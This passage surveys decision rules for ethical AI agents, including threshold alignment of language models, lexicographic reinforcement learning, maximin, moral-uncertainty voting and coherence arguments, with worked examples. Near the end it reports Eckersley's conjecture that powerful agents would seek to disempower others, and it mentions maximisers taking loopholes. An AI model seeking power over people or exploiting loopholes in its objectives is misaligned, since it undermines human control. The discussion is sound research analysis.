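Critics of Heitzig's agenda also question whether maximising is the main danger. They argue that any highly capable agent whose goals conflict with ours could do great harm, and that a world that is one tenth paperclips and otherwise full of things nobody values is no better than one made entirely of paperclips. Heitzig replies that people might survive an agent that used a tenth of the world. He considers avoiding maximisation necessary for safety but not sufficient. Another critic holds that any coherent agent maximises some utility function. Heitzig accepts that one can always invent a function that an agent's behaviour maximises, but says this does not mean the agent chose its behaviour by searching for that function's maximum.

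### Thresholds for language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models as they write an answer, without retraining them. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one target reward while requiring other rewards to reach set thresholds. A designer might ask for the most helpful answer that scores at least 0.7 for harmlessness. This threshold would rule out an answer that scores 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness in favour of one that scores 0.7 and 0.72, even though the first has the higher total.

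SITAlign gives each secondary reward a weight that depends on how hard its threshold is to meet. A reward that comfortably exceeds its threshold gets no weight, while one that would otherwise fall short gets enough weight to reach it. The model then uses the combined score to choose among likely next tokens, which are words or parts of words. An exact calculation would require knowing how every possible continuation would turn out, so SITAlign uses an approximation based on existing trained models.

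This is a more limited form of satisficing than Simon's, because the agent still maximises its main reward. The thresholds protect only qualities that someone thought to measure, and each measure can have its own loopholes. A quantiliser's bound covers harms that nobody foresaw, but only if the designer has a trustworthy base distribution.

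## Constraints, priorities and worst-case rules

A threshold on harmlessness stops a language model from compensating for a harmful answer with extra helpfulness. In a weighted sum, by contrast, enough of one value can always outweigh a loss of another. Several other rules also limit trade-offs between values. A hard constraint excludes every option that breaks it. Lexicographic priority ranks goals, and a lower goal counts only when options tie on all higher ones. Maximin compares options by their worst possible results.

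Suppose a delivery robot can take one of three routes.

| Route | Injuries per million trips | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Park | 1 | 40 |
| Side streets | 2 | 15 |
| Main road | 50 | 10 |

A robot that gives safety strict priority goes through the park, spending an extra 25 minutes on every trip to prevent one injury per million trips. A robot that takes the fastest route with at most 5 injuries per million uses the side streets. A weighted sum can lead to any of the three routes. If the designer counts each injury per million as less than about 0.1 minutes, the robot takes the main road, and if she counts it as more than 25 minutes, it takes the park. If roadworks close the park and the side streets, the constraint of at most 5 injuries leaves no permissible route, while the priority rule still picks the safest one open.

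Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics combine both ideas. The first law forbids a robot to harm a human being or to allow harm through inaction, and the later laws apply only where they don't conflict with it. Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, objects that the first law doesn't define harm and gives no guidance when every option harms someone, as can happen in medicine or war. The law also doesn't specify how likely harm must be before an action is forbidden. Almost any action could hurt somebody, so a robot that took the law literally could hardly do anything.

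### Romanova's base game

Romanova's dissertation, *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods* (Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, 2025), proposes a similar ordering for AI systems that manage companies. She argues that machine learning works like a sensor. Her classifiers could flag suspicious emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, for example, but could not decide what to do about them. Deciding requires a strategy, meaning a complete plan for all circumstances, which she wants the system to calculate with game theory.

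In this design, law and ethics first limit which games the system considers, who takes part and which strategies are open to it, so it never weighs an illegal plan against a legal one. Romanova implements this by ranking games. The system solves games with mandatory requirements first, and a "base game" of protecting human life ranks highest. Romanova makes this a separate game with its own payoffs and strategy, whereas in chess the equivalent rule, against leaving one's king in check, is part of the game itself. She adds that the base game must not be zero-sum, since nobody should design a system that has to lose lives.

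Her example is a company deciding whether to buy expensive safety equipment that it may never need. The other player is nature, which picks the weather at random. A protected person counts as 1 and an unprotected one as −1.

| Equipment | Regular disasters | Medium danger | Good weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| High grade | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Low grade | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Romanova solves this game by maximin. The worst result is 1 with high-grade equipment and −1 with the others, so the system buys high grade. She thinks the person at risk would find this rule the most obvious and that a society might make it compulsory for autonomous systems. She rejects the Hurwicz criterion, which mixes the best and worst results, because the person would not want the system to rely on optimistic forecasts. She also rejects minimax regret, which measures how much better another choice would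 have turned out, because the system should aim to win rather than focus on possible losses.

The example can't support any of these preferences. High-grade equipment is at least as good as the alternatives in every kind of weather, so all these rules select it. The only exception is a Hurwicz rule with complete optimism, which is based only on the best results, and those are equal for all three options.

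The game also has only one real player, because the weather has no payoffs. There is nobody to share a gain with, so calling the game non-zero-sum doesn't help solve it. The standard argument for maximin doesn't apply either, because it assumes an opponent in a zero-sum game, and the weather doesn't act to minimise the player's payoff.

### An example in which the rules disagree

The rules lead to different choices once equipment has a cost. Suppose high-grade equipment costs 0.6, average equipment 0.2 and low-grade equipment nothing, on the same scale as the payoffs. Suppose also that disasters have a 5 per cent chance, medium danger 25 per cent and good weather 70 per cent.

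| Equipment | Disasters (5%) | Medium danger (25%) | Good weather (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High grade | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | −1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Low grade | −1 | −1 | 1 |

For minimax regret, we take the best payoff available in each kind of weather and subtract what the chosen equipment gives. In good weather the best payoff is 1, so high-grade equipment has a regret of 0.6. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The Hurwicz rule gives an option the score

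$$H = \alpha \times \text{best payoff} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{worst payoff}$$

where $\alpha$ is the degree of optimism, here 0.8.

| Rule | High grade | Average | Low grade | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin: worst payoff | 0.4 | −1.2 | −1 | High grade |
| Minimax regret: largest regret | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | High grade |
| Expected value | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Average |
| Cheapest with at least a 90% chance of protection | 100% | 95% | 70% | Average |
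| Hurwicz with optimism 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Low grade |

Maximin ignores probabilities, so it would select high-grade equipment even if disasters struck once in a million years. Expected value favours high-grade over average equipment only when the chance of a disaster is above 20 per cent. The Hurwicz rule also ignores probabilities and uses only the best and worst payoffs of each option. It never selects average equipment, at any degree of optimism, because both of those payoffs are 0.2 lower than for low-grade equipment.

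Maximin and minimax regret also lead to different choices if high-grade equipment costs 1.5. Maximin still selects it, because a certain −0.5 is better than a possible −1. Minimax regret now selects average equipment, because its largest regret is 0.7, compared with 1.5 for high-grade equipment.

A supporter of the base game could object that −1 is far too mild a payoff for leaving someone unprotected. An expected-value maximiser can account for this, since it also buys high-grade equipment if the payoff for being unprotected is below −7. A rule that gives protection strict priority makes the same purchase whatever the cost, because it uses money only to break ties.

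Romanova acknowledges that this caution can be wrong for a group, because expensive equipment may use up money needed for something more vital. With a budget of 0.6, for example, the company can buy high-grade equipment for one worker and leave the other two with low-grade equipment, or buy average equipment for all three. In a disaster, the first plan protects one worker and the second none, so a maximin rule based on the number of workers protected favours the first. Yet on average the first plan protects 2.4 workers and the second 2.85. For decisions about groups, Romanova suggests scoring strategies with measures such as the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals. The designer would then have to decide how much each goal is worth relative to the others, which the ranking of games was supposed to avoid.

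### Learning a priority order

In these examples we know the payoffs and probabilities, but a reinforcement learner has to discover them. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed algorithms that learn to pursue several rewards in order of priority. One extends Q-learning by storing a separate table of values for each reward. In every state, it first keeps the actions whose value for the top reward is within a small tolerance $\tau$ of the best. Among these, it keeps those that are nearly best for the second reward, and so on.

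For instance, suppose three actions have safety values of 10, 9.95 and 7, and speed values of 2, 6 and 9. With a tolerance of 0.1, the agent drops the third action and takes the second, which is almost as safe as the first and much faster. With a tolerance of 0.01, it takes the first.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this method learns the right priorities if there are finitely many states and actions, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the tolerance is smaller than any real difference between the values of two actions. The designer usually can't know those differences in advance. With a larger tolerance, the long-run loss on the top reward is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, small concessions at each step can add up to a hundred times the tolerance.

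Thresholds over a whole task are harder to learn. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that the few earlier methods were heuristics without guarantees and sometimes never reached their goal. The Bellman equation, which lets ordinary learners calculate a state's value from the values of the states that follow, does not apply to these thresholds. For example, if a robot may cause at most one unit of damage per day, what it should do in a given room depends on how much damage it has already caused, which a description of the room doesn't include.

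Skalse and colleagues compared their methods with constrained learners, which maximise reward while keeping some measure of harm below a set limit. A constrained learner must be given an achievable limit, whereas a lexicographic learner looks for the safest behaviour available. In one test, agents crossed a large grid with unsafe squares, and at each step had a 10 per cent chance of moving in a random direction. The lexicographic version of a deep Q-learner was the safest agent, but it earned no reward. An agent that puts safety strictly first has little incentive to cross if every crossing carries some risk. Two other lexicographic learners were about as safe as two of the constrained ones and earned the most reward.

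In another test, agents drove a car through a busy junction. None of them had noticeably fewer collisions than a driver acting at random, but the lexicographic agents got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. It would be alarming in a real car, because an agent that can't improve on its first priority moves on to the second, whereas a hard constraint would keep such a car off the road.

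### Replacing a priority with a weight

A designer can sometimes get the effect of a priority from an ordinary maximiser. Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez (2022), in *Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies*, studied what they call ethical multi-objective Markov games. A Markov game is played in steps, and the players' actions determine the state in which they choose next. In these games, each agent has an individual reward $R_0$, a penalty $R_N$ for breaking moral requirements and a reward $R_E$ for praiseworthy acts. The agent should do as well as possible morally, and only then as well as possible for itself. The designer replaces this ordering with a single reward:

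$$R = R_0 + w\,(R_N + R_E)$$

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved that a large enough weight $w$ makes every Nash equilibrium of the new game ethical, provided each agent has a best ethical policy that doesn't depend on what the others do. The proof relies on there being finitely many fixed policies, which guarantees a smallest moral shortfall. Some weight therefore makes even that shortfall outweigh any selfish gain. If moral differences could be arbitrarily small, there might be no such weight.

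In their example, two agents cross a grid to reach their destinations, and rubbish sometimes blocks the way of one of them. An agent gets 20 for arriving and −1 for every other step. It loses 10 for pushing the rubbish onto the other agent and earns 10 for pushing it into a bin. For the agent on the right, using the bin has an individual value of 0.59 and a moral value of 2.4, after discounting. Pushing the rubbish aside harmlessly has values of 2.27 and 0. The two policies are equally good when

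$$0.59 + 2.4w = 2.27$$

or $w = 0.7$. The same calculation for the other agent gives 0.49, so a weight of 0.71 is enough for both. Two ordinary Q-learners with this combined reward learned to use the bin, and each gave up about 6 per cent of its individual reward.

The weight works only for the environment in which the designer calculated it. In a simulated moral dilemma on a bridge, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) found that a weight of 0.53 was enough when the agent always started from the same state, but the weight was 3.45 for training with random starting states. The single sum also combines all the moral duties into one total for the agent to maximise, whereas an agent that reasons about its obligations can put one strictly above another. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues add that testing whether a game meets their main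 condition is an open problem.

Even a perfectly learned priority may be the wrong one. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) criticise later work by Rodriguez-Soto and others for ranking values in a fixed order. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but most philosophers think that the relative importance of such considerations can change with the situation. A robot that always ranked children's welfare above promises would wrongly comfort a child with a grazed knee before keeping a promise to bring someone urgent medicine. Knoks and Slavkovik also object to counting the agent's own achievement as one of the moral values. An agent that ranks achievement above any of the others will sometimes put its own task before a moral concern.

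### Limits that hold on average

Suppose a designer allows an agent an average of one harmful act per day. One agent commits one each day, while another commits none for nine days and ten on the tenth. Both satisfy the constraint, but the second agent's nine harmless days don't help the people it harms on the tenth.

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested whether agents can learn a limit for each episode. They used Craftax, a survival game in which agents gather resources and fight monsters. In one of three dilemmas, killing harmless animals was an easy way to get food, though the agent could grow plants instead. Their rule gives an episode with game score $R$ and $v$ violations the utility

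$$u = \frac{R}{1+e^{-12(k+0.5-v)}} - v$$

where $k$ is the number of violations allowed. With one allowed, a score of 30 is worth about 28.9 after one violation. After a second violation, the fraction is almost zero and the utility falls to about −1.9. A smoothed threshold of this kind makes the score count only while the agent stays within its limit.

Singh and colleagues compared this rule with fixed penalties, a range of linear weights, and a penalty that adjusts to keep average violations within the limit. All four methods offered the same trade-off between average score and average violations, but they differed in the worst tenth of episodes. Among agents with similar average scores and a limit of one violation, these episodes averaged 1.04 violations under the threshold rule, 1.14 with the adjusting penalty and 2.20 with linear weights. The threshold agent could observe its running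 totals, but a weighted agent with the same information did not match its result, so the improvement came from the rule.

The agent that learned this rule is still a maximiser. The threshold is part of its utility function $u$, and it chooses by maximising the expected value of $u$. The limit also works as an allowance. Singh and colleagues set the penalty for a permitted violation below the agent's typical gain from it, about 2.5 points in the dilemma about animals, so that the agent would have a reason to use its allowance.

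### Maximin among people

Romanova applies maximin to kinds of weather, while Istrate's Rawlsian concept applies it to people by favouring the worst-off player. Leben defends applying maximin to people in the design of robots. In his view, morality evolved to help self-interested organisms cooperate, so we can judge moral theories by how well they do this. He argues that the best solution is the contract theory of the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would accept if they did not know their own place in society. Leben concludes that they would choose maximin, and he applies it to self-driving cars, rescue robots and weapons.

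The standard Prisoner's Dilemma gives Leben's argument some support. If the other player cooperates, the worse-off player gets 3 if you cooperate and 1 if you defect. If the other player defects, the worse-off player gets 1 if you cooperate and 2 if you defect. An agent that follows Leben's rule and can predict the other player's move therefore cooperates when the other player will cooperate and defects otherwise. An agent that uses maximin to guard against the other player's worst move defects in both cases.

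Experiments by Woodgate and her colleagues, reported in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Woodgate, 2025), also support the rule of giving priority to the worst-off. In a simulation of berry harvesting, societies of learning agents that followed the rule were fairer and had higher total welfare and more cooperative norms than societies without it. But in another experiment, societies whose agents combined several moral principles were fairer and more sustainable than those whose agents followed only one. Woodgate argues that every principle has some implications that people find unacceptable.

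Maximin can require large sacrifices from everyone else for a small gain to the worst-off person. Suppose a rescue robot can give one badly injured person a 10 per cent chance of survival and five others 99 per cent each, or give the first person 12 per cent and the others 13 per cent each. Maximin selects the second plan because the worst-off person does slightly better, although the expected number of survivors falls from about 5 to less than 1. The economist John Harsanyi objected to Rawls in the 1970s that people who did not know their own place in society would choose the highest average utility. Leben regards it as an advantage that maximin can give a unique answer even in the hardest dilemmas. But when somebody will die whatever the robot does, the worst result is the same for every option, and the rule needs a further step, such as comparing the next-worst-off person.

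### Taking risks on behalf of others

An agent can be cautious without going as far as maximin. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whether artificial agents should be risk-neutral, as expected-value maximisers are. In one of her cases, a rescue centre can send its only team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three and otherwise saves nobody. The second choice saves 1.5 people on average, so a risk-neutral centre always makes it, and would still do so if the chance were only 34 per cent. Thoma expects many people would choose to save one person for certain, and she sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

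In another case, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Changing lanes causes fewer deaths on average, 0.002 instead of 0.003, but many drivers would stay in lane to avoid any chance of killing two people.

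Thoma argues that the right attitude to risk depends on whom the agent represents. If it acts for an individual user, it should be as cautious as a reasonable user might be. Designers could let users set the level of caution or, if they don't know the user's attitude, choose the most cautious reasonable one. But a designer or regulator decides for thousands of agents at once, and at that scale caution in each single case almost certainly leads to more deaths. If rescue centres face the first case 100 times, always taking the gamble saves 150 people on average, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is below 0.5 per cent. In 100,000 cases like the second, always changing lanes leads to about 200 deaths and always staying in lane to about 300.

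This is also an argument against maximin. A maximin agent would still refuse the whole series of 100 gambles because the worst possible result is that all of them fail, even though the chance of that is less than one in $10^{30}$.

Thoma doesn't think this settles whom an agent should represent. People can reasonably disagree about risk, which is a reason to let users decide. It also seems unfair to hold users responsible for a choice that makes sense only as part of a policy for thousands of cases. But if every user chooses caution, more people die overall.

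The argument from large numbers requires the risks to be independent. Suppose a company buys the average safety equipment from the earlier example for 1,000 workers at sites with unrelated weather. It will almost certainly get a higher total payoff than with high-grade equipment, about 700 instead of 400, but it will also almost certainly leave about 50 workers unprotected. Whether that is acceptable depends on the payoff for an unprotected worker, and having many workers doesn't settle the question. If all 1,000 work at the same site, a single disaster leaves all of them unprotected, and the company's decision is as much of a gamble as it would be for one worker.

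## Can such rules be consistent, fair to many people, and computable?

Maximin, strict priorities and targets for an average can all lead to choices that no expected-utility maximiser would make. Defenders of maximising think this counts against the rules, because an agent that makes such choices may give up things it values and get nothing in return.

### The case for maximising

By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms:

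- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X, and otherwise Z, to the same chance of Y, and otherwise Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

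A delivery robot that puts safety strictly first violates continuity. Let X be a safe trip of 10 minutes, Y an equally safe trip of 40 minutes, and Z a slightly more dangerous trip. Any mixture of X and Z is less safe than Y, however small the chance of Z, so the robot never prefers the mixture to Y.

Maximin violates independence. A maximin agent prefers a certain 4 to a coin toss between 3 and 10. But if each option is available with only a half chance, and the agent otherwise gets 0, the worst result is 0 in both cases and the agent is indifferent. The SatisfIA shopper who wants three apples on average also violates independence, because that shopper prefers a coin toss between none and six to either result for certain, while the expected utility of a coin toss lies between the utilities of its two results.

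The usual defence of the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent paying for something it could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, which she prefers to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because in each case the extra prestige is worth the small loss of pay. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because it pays $1,000 more. The dean lets her swap the full professorship for the assistant one, then the assistant for the associate, then the associate for the full, and takes a $20 bribe each time. She ends up with the offer she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

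She could stop early if she knew the dean's plan, but Gustafsson describes another pump that works even on someone who foresees every offer. The dean first offers to let her keep the full professorship for $20, with no further offers. If she refuses, he offers the associate post, and if she refuses that, the assistant post. She could keep the full professorship for free by refusing all three, but she knows that she would accept the last offer, so at the second she would take the associate post to avoid the assistant one. Refusing the first offer therefore means getting the associate post, and she would rather pay the $20.

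Gustafsson finds money pumps that he considers compelling against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but only something close to a money pump against agents that violate continuity. The money-pump case is therefore weakest against rules with strict priorities, which violate continuity. Maximin has a simpler fault, because an agent that follows only this rule is indifferent between a coin toss for 0 or 10 and a coin toss for 0 or 5, so it would swap the first for the second.

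### Options that an agent cannot rank

Completeness matters most for ethical agents, because many moral choices involve values that are hard to compare. *There are no coherence theorems* gives the example of someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference, her preferences are incomplete.

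Such a gap seems to allow a money pump. She owns the egg and swaps it for the album, since she does not prefer the egg. She then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar, since she does not prefer the album to that either. She has lost a dollar through two swaps she had no reason to refuse. An indifferent person would have refused the second swap, because she would prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar.

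The essay replies that nothing forces her to make both swaps. She can follow a rule of never choosing an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, she refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album, which violates none of her preferences. The essay also disputes the common claim in AI safety that mathematical theorems show agents must maximise expected utility or accept avoidable losses. The complete class theorem comes close to showing this, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

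The rule requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, and it makes the agent's choices depend on its history. If two agents hold the album and get the same offer, one may accept and the other refuse because it once held the egg. Gustafsson's arguments assume that only the options still open should matter, and *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* questions this assumption. The rule also requires foresight. If the album unexpectedly disappears and the agent has to choose between the egg minus one dollar and the egg minus two, it cannot obey the rule. One can also object that an agent that always keeps the album after giving up the egg has in effect started to prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar. Even so, a designer can leave gaps in an agent's preferences without making it easy to exploit, provided the agent can plan ahead and keep records.

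The economist Amartya Sen allowed for such gaps by distinguishing optimising from maximising. Optimising means choosing an option that is at least as good as every alternative, while maximising, in his sense, means choosing one that no alternative beats. A donkey that cannot rank two haystacks has no optimal choice, but it can maximise by eating either one, because neither haystack beats the other and both beat starving. The expected-utility maximisers of earlier sections are optimisers in Sen's sense, because they rank all their options on a single numerical scale.

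Sen also argued that reasonable choices can depend on which options are available. A polite guest takes an apple rather than nothing from a bowl of two, but takes nothing when only one apple is left, so that someone else can have it. No fixed utilities for "apple" and "nothing" can reproduce both choices.

Menu dependence is harder to defend in minimax regret. In the earlier example of costly safety equipment, this rule selected high-grade equipment. Suppose a supplier adds an experimental model with payoffs of −3 in disasters, −3 in medium danger and 2.5 in good weather. The largest regret is now 2.1 for high-grade equipment, 1.7 for average, 1.8 for low-grade and 3.8 for the experimental model. The rule switches from high-grade to average equipment because of a model it does not select. Unlike the guest, who changes her choice out of politeness, the company has no comparable reason to switch.

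### Is every agent a maximiser?

Some people argue that every agent maximises something. If we assign a utility of 1 to whatever an agent does and 0 to everything else, then every agent maximises utility, including the polite guest and the academic who pays the dean.

Gustafsson considers a version of this argument in which the academic says that paying $20 for the full professorship is a different outcome from paying $20 for it when she could have kept it for free. He replies that if we can divide outcomes as finely as we like, the axioms rule out no sequence of choices. He would treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. On this test, the guest can reasonably distinguish taking the last apple from taking one of several, but Gustafsson argues that the academic can't reasonably care about having missed a free option.

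The programs also differ, whatever we call them. Suppose an agent goes through a list of plans and stops at the first one with a payoff of at least 3. We can say that it maximises a function that gives 1 to that plan and 0 to all the others, but we can't write that function until we know which plan the agent will choose, so we can't use it to predict the choice. If we then add a thousand plans to the end of the list, including one that scores 100 through a loophole, an agent that searches for the highest payoff takes the loophole, while the threshold agent stops where it did before.

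### Ranking outcomes for many people

An agent that serves several people has to combine their preferences, and the result can be inconsistent even if each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose three people rank three options as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Bob | B | C | A |
| Cai | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A robot that followed the majority on each pair would have cyclic preferences like the academic's.

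The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting methods have related problems. Suppose there are at least three options, and a method has to turn every possible combination of people's rankings into one consistent ranking. It cannot meet all three of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two options.
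- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow's theorem assumes that people submit only rankings. A method that also used the strength of their preferences could avoid the theorem's impossibility result, but it would have to compare strengths between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* explain that a person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities still represent the same preferences if we multiply them all by a positive number or add a constant to them all. Suppose Ann's utility is 3 for a park and 1 for a museum, and Bob's is 2 for the park and 3 for the museum. The park has the higher total, 5 against 4. If we triple Bob's numbers, his preferences stay the same, but the museum now has the higher total, 10 against 9. Every design that adds up payoffs or identifies the worst-off person therefore needs a common scale, chosen in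 advance.

John Nash's bargaining solution does not need a common scale. It selects the outcome with the highest product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If Ann and Bob would otherwise get 0, the products are 6 for the park and 3 for the museum. Tripling Bob's numbers triples both products, so the park still wins. But the result depends on what happens without an agreement and can be very unequal. In a bargaining problem from the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, the Nash solution gives Luke 1/14 of the good and Matthew the rest. The proportional solution, which fixes the ratio between their gains, gives Luke 7/23, or about 30 per cent.

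### Eckersley's case against exact utility functions

Even a common scale of welfare does not remove all the conflicts. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) draws on results in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One of these results, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, compares four populations. The numbers here are only illustrative.

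1. A thousand people have excellent lives, with a welfare of 100 each.
2. The same people have 101 each, and another million people have lives barely worth living, with a welfare of 1 each. This seems no worse than the first population, because the original people gain and the new lives are worth living.
3. All 1,001,000 people have a welfare of 2. This seems at least as good as the second population, since it is perfectly equal and has nearly twice the total welfare.
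4. Everyone has a welfare of 3. This is better than the third population because everyone gains.

It follows that the fourth population is better than the first. Yet many people think that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. If the first population is one of this kind, the four judgments form a cycle, and no exact utility function is consistent with all of them.

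Eckersley argues that this is a practical problem for AI systems that make high-stakes decisions. A system that allocates doctors' time, for example, makes trade-offs between patients' length of life, quality of life and fertility. Learning the utility function from human feedback does not help if the result is still an exact ranking, because people's answers contain the same conflicts. Eckersley concludes that such systems should be uncertain about some comparisons.

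One way to do this is to leave some outcomes unranked, as with the egg and the album. Eckersley proved that the system must then leave open at least two comparisons in such a cycle. If it left only one open, transitivity would settle that comparison from the others.

The other way is to give each possible ranking a probability. Every consistent ranking breaks at least one of the four judgments, so the judgments' probabilities of being broken add up to at least 1. At least one judgment must then have a probability of 1/4 or more of being broken. For a cycle of $n$ judgments, this minimum is $1/n$. The system could take the action most likely to be best if its probability of being best exceeds the next action's by a set margin, and otherwise ask a person.

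These theorems still allow a designer to use an exact utility function if the designer accepts, as some philosophers do, that enough lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Eckersley replies that there is too little agreement on this question to build any answer to it into powerful systems.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will do so only if others threaten a wide range of objectives. Neither conjecture has a proof. The second is doubtful because more power could help an agent under most of the rankings it considers possible, so it might seek power without knowing which ranking is right.

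### Letting moral theories vote

A designer who is unsure which moral theory is right can let several theories influence the agent. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, gave each theory a credence, the designer's degree of belief in it. If all the theories measured value on one scale, the agent could add up their rewards, weighted by credence. Without a common scale, a theory would gain influence just because its units were smaller and its numbers therefore larger.

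In their first method, Nash voting, a separate learner for each theory casts a fixed budget of votes for and against actions, and credence in that theory determines how much the votes count. The learners vote tactically. In a single trolley problem, where the agent can divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one, both learners put all their votes on their favourite action. The theory with the higher credence therefore wins, however many lives are at stake. Compromises also never win. When the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people or do nothing, it never diverted the trolley under Nash voting, although this was the second-best option under both theories. With two trolley problems in a row, the learners saved some of their votes when little was at stake in the first.

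Variance voting prevents tactical votes by calculating them directly from each theory's values. The agent chooses the action $a$ with the highest score

$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $C_i$ is the credence in theory $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the long-run value of action $a$ in situation $s$ according to that theory, and $\mu_i(s)$ is the average value of the available actions. To get $\sigma_i$, we average the variance of the actions' values over all the situations the agent meets and take the square root.

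Suppose half of an agent's dilemmas put two people in the trolley's path and half put ten, and diverting the trolley always harms one other person. Under utilitarianism, diverting it has a value of −1 and doing nothing has a value of −2 or −10. Under deontology, which here counts only harm the agent causes, diverting it has a value of −1 and doing nothing has a value of 0. Then $\sigma$ is about 3.2 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. The agent diverts the trolley only if its credence in utilitarianism is above 86 per cent when two people are at risk, or above 42 per cent when ten are.

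Adding a doomsday button with a value of −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology raises $\sigma$ to about 140 for utilitarianism and 4.5 for deontology, even though neither theory favours pressing it. The credence in utilitarianism needed to save the ten people therefore rises from 42 to 78 per cent. Ecoffet and Lehman found a similar change in their trained agents. As Arrow's theorem would suggest, variance voting respects unanimous preferences but lets irrelevant options alter the result. The button did not affect Nash voting, but Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting can violate unanimous preferences.

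The experiments used small grids, simple versions of the theories and credences set by the designer. Woodgate later found that agents with several moral principles formed fairer societies, which gives some further support to combining theories, though in a different setting. However, voting does not resolve Eckersley's objection. Once the values of $\sigma$ have settled, variance voting is equivalent to maximising one weighted sum of rewards, so the agent still has an exact utility function.

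### What an agent can compute in time

Finding a Nash equilibrium can take too long even when everyone's payoffs are known. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) explains that a computer can solve a two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. For other games, even with two players, the problem is PPAD-complete. An equilibrium always exists, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard, as is Istrate's problem of finding Kantian strategies.

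Correlated equilibria are easier to find. In these, players follow a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and nobody gains by ignoring it. A computer can find one in polynomial time, though finding the best one can be NP-hard in games with many players.

An agent that cares about consequences has similar difficulties even without opponents. The following table assumes that the agent can instantly look up the moral value of any plan, has $n$ possible actions, and never repeats one.

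| Task | How the work grows |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate, or always defect | Not at all |
| Find the best single action | In proportion to $n$ |
| Find the best plan of up to two actions | With $n^2$ |
| Find the best combination of any number of actions | With $2^n$ |
| Find the best combination when order matters | With $n!$ |

Ten actions, each used at most once, can form 1,023 combinations but almost 9.9 million ordered plans. The agent also has to predict each plan's effects, and in general networks of causes and effects, even approximate predictions are NP-hard. If the agent sees only part of its surroundings and plans over an unlimited number of steps, no algorithm can find the best plan in every case.

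Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is true of a machine that must find the best answer to every problem, but most of these results concern worst cases. Many problems are much easier, for instance when the causes and effects form a simple chain.

Time limits can make a simple rule better than an ideal one. Suppose the best rescue plan is worth 10, a rule of thumb immediately gives a plan worth 8, and every second of delay reduces the value by 1. The rule of thumb does better if finding the best plan takes more than two seconds. An agent that checks a thousand plans a second would need nearly three hours to check all 9.9 million. It could stop early and use the best plan found so far, but that plan might be worse than the rule's.

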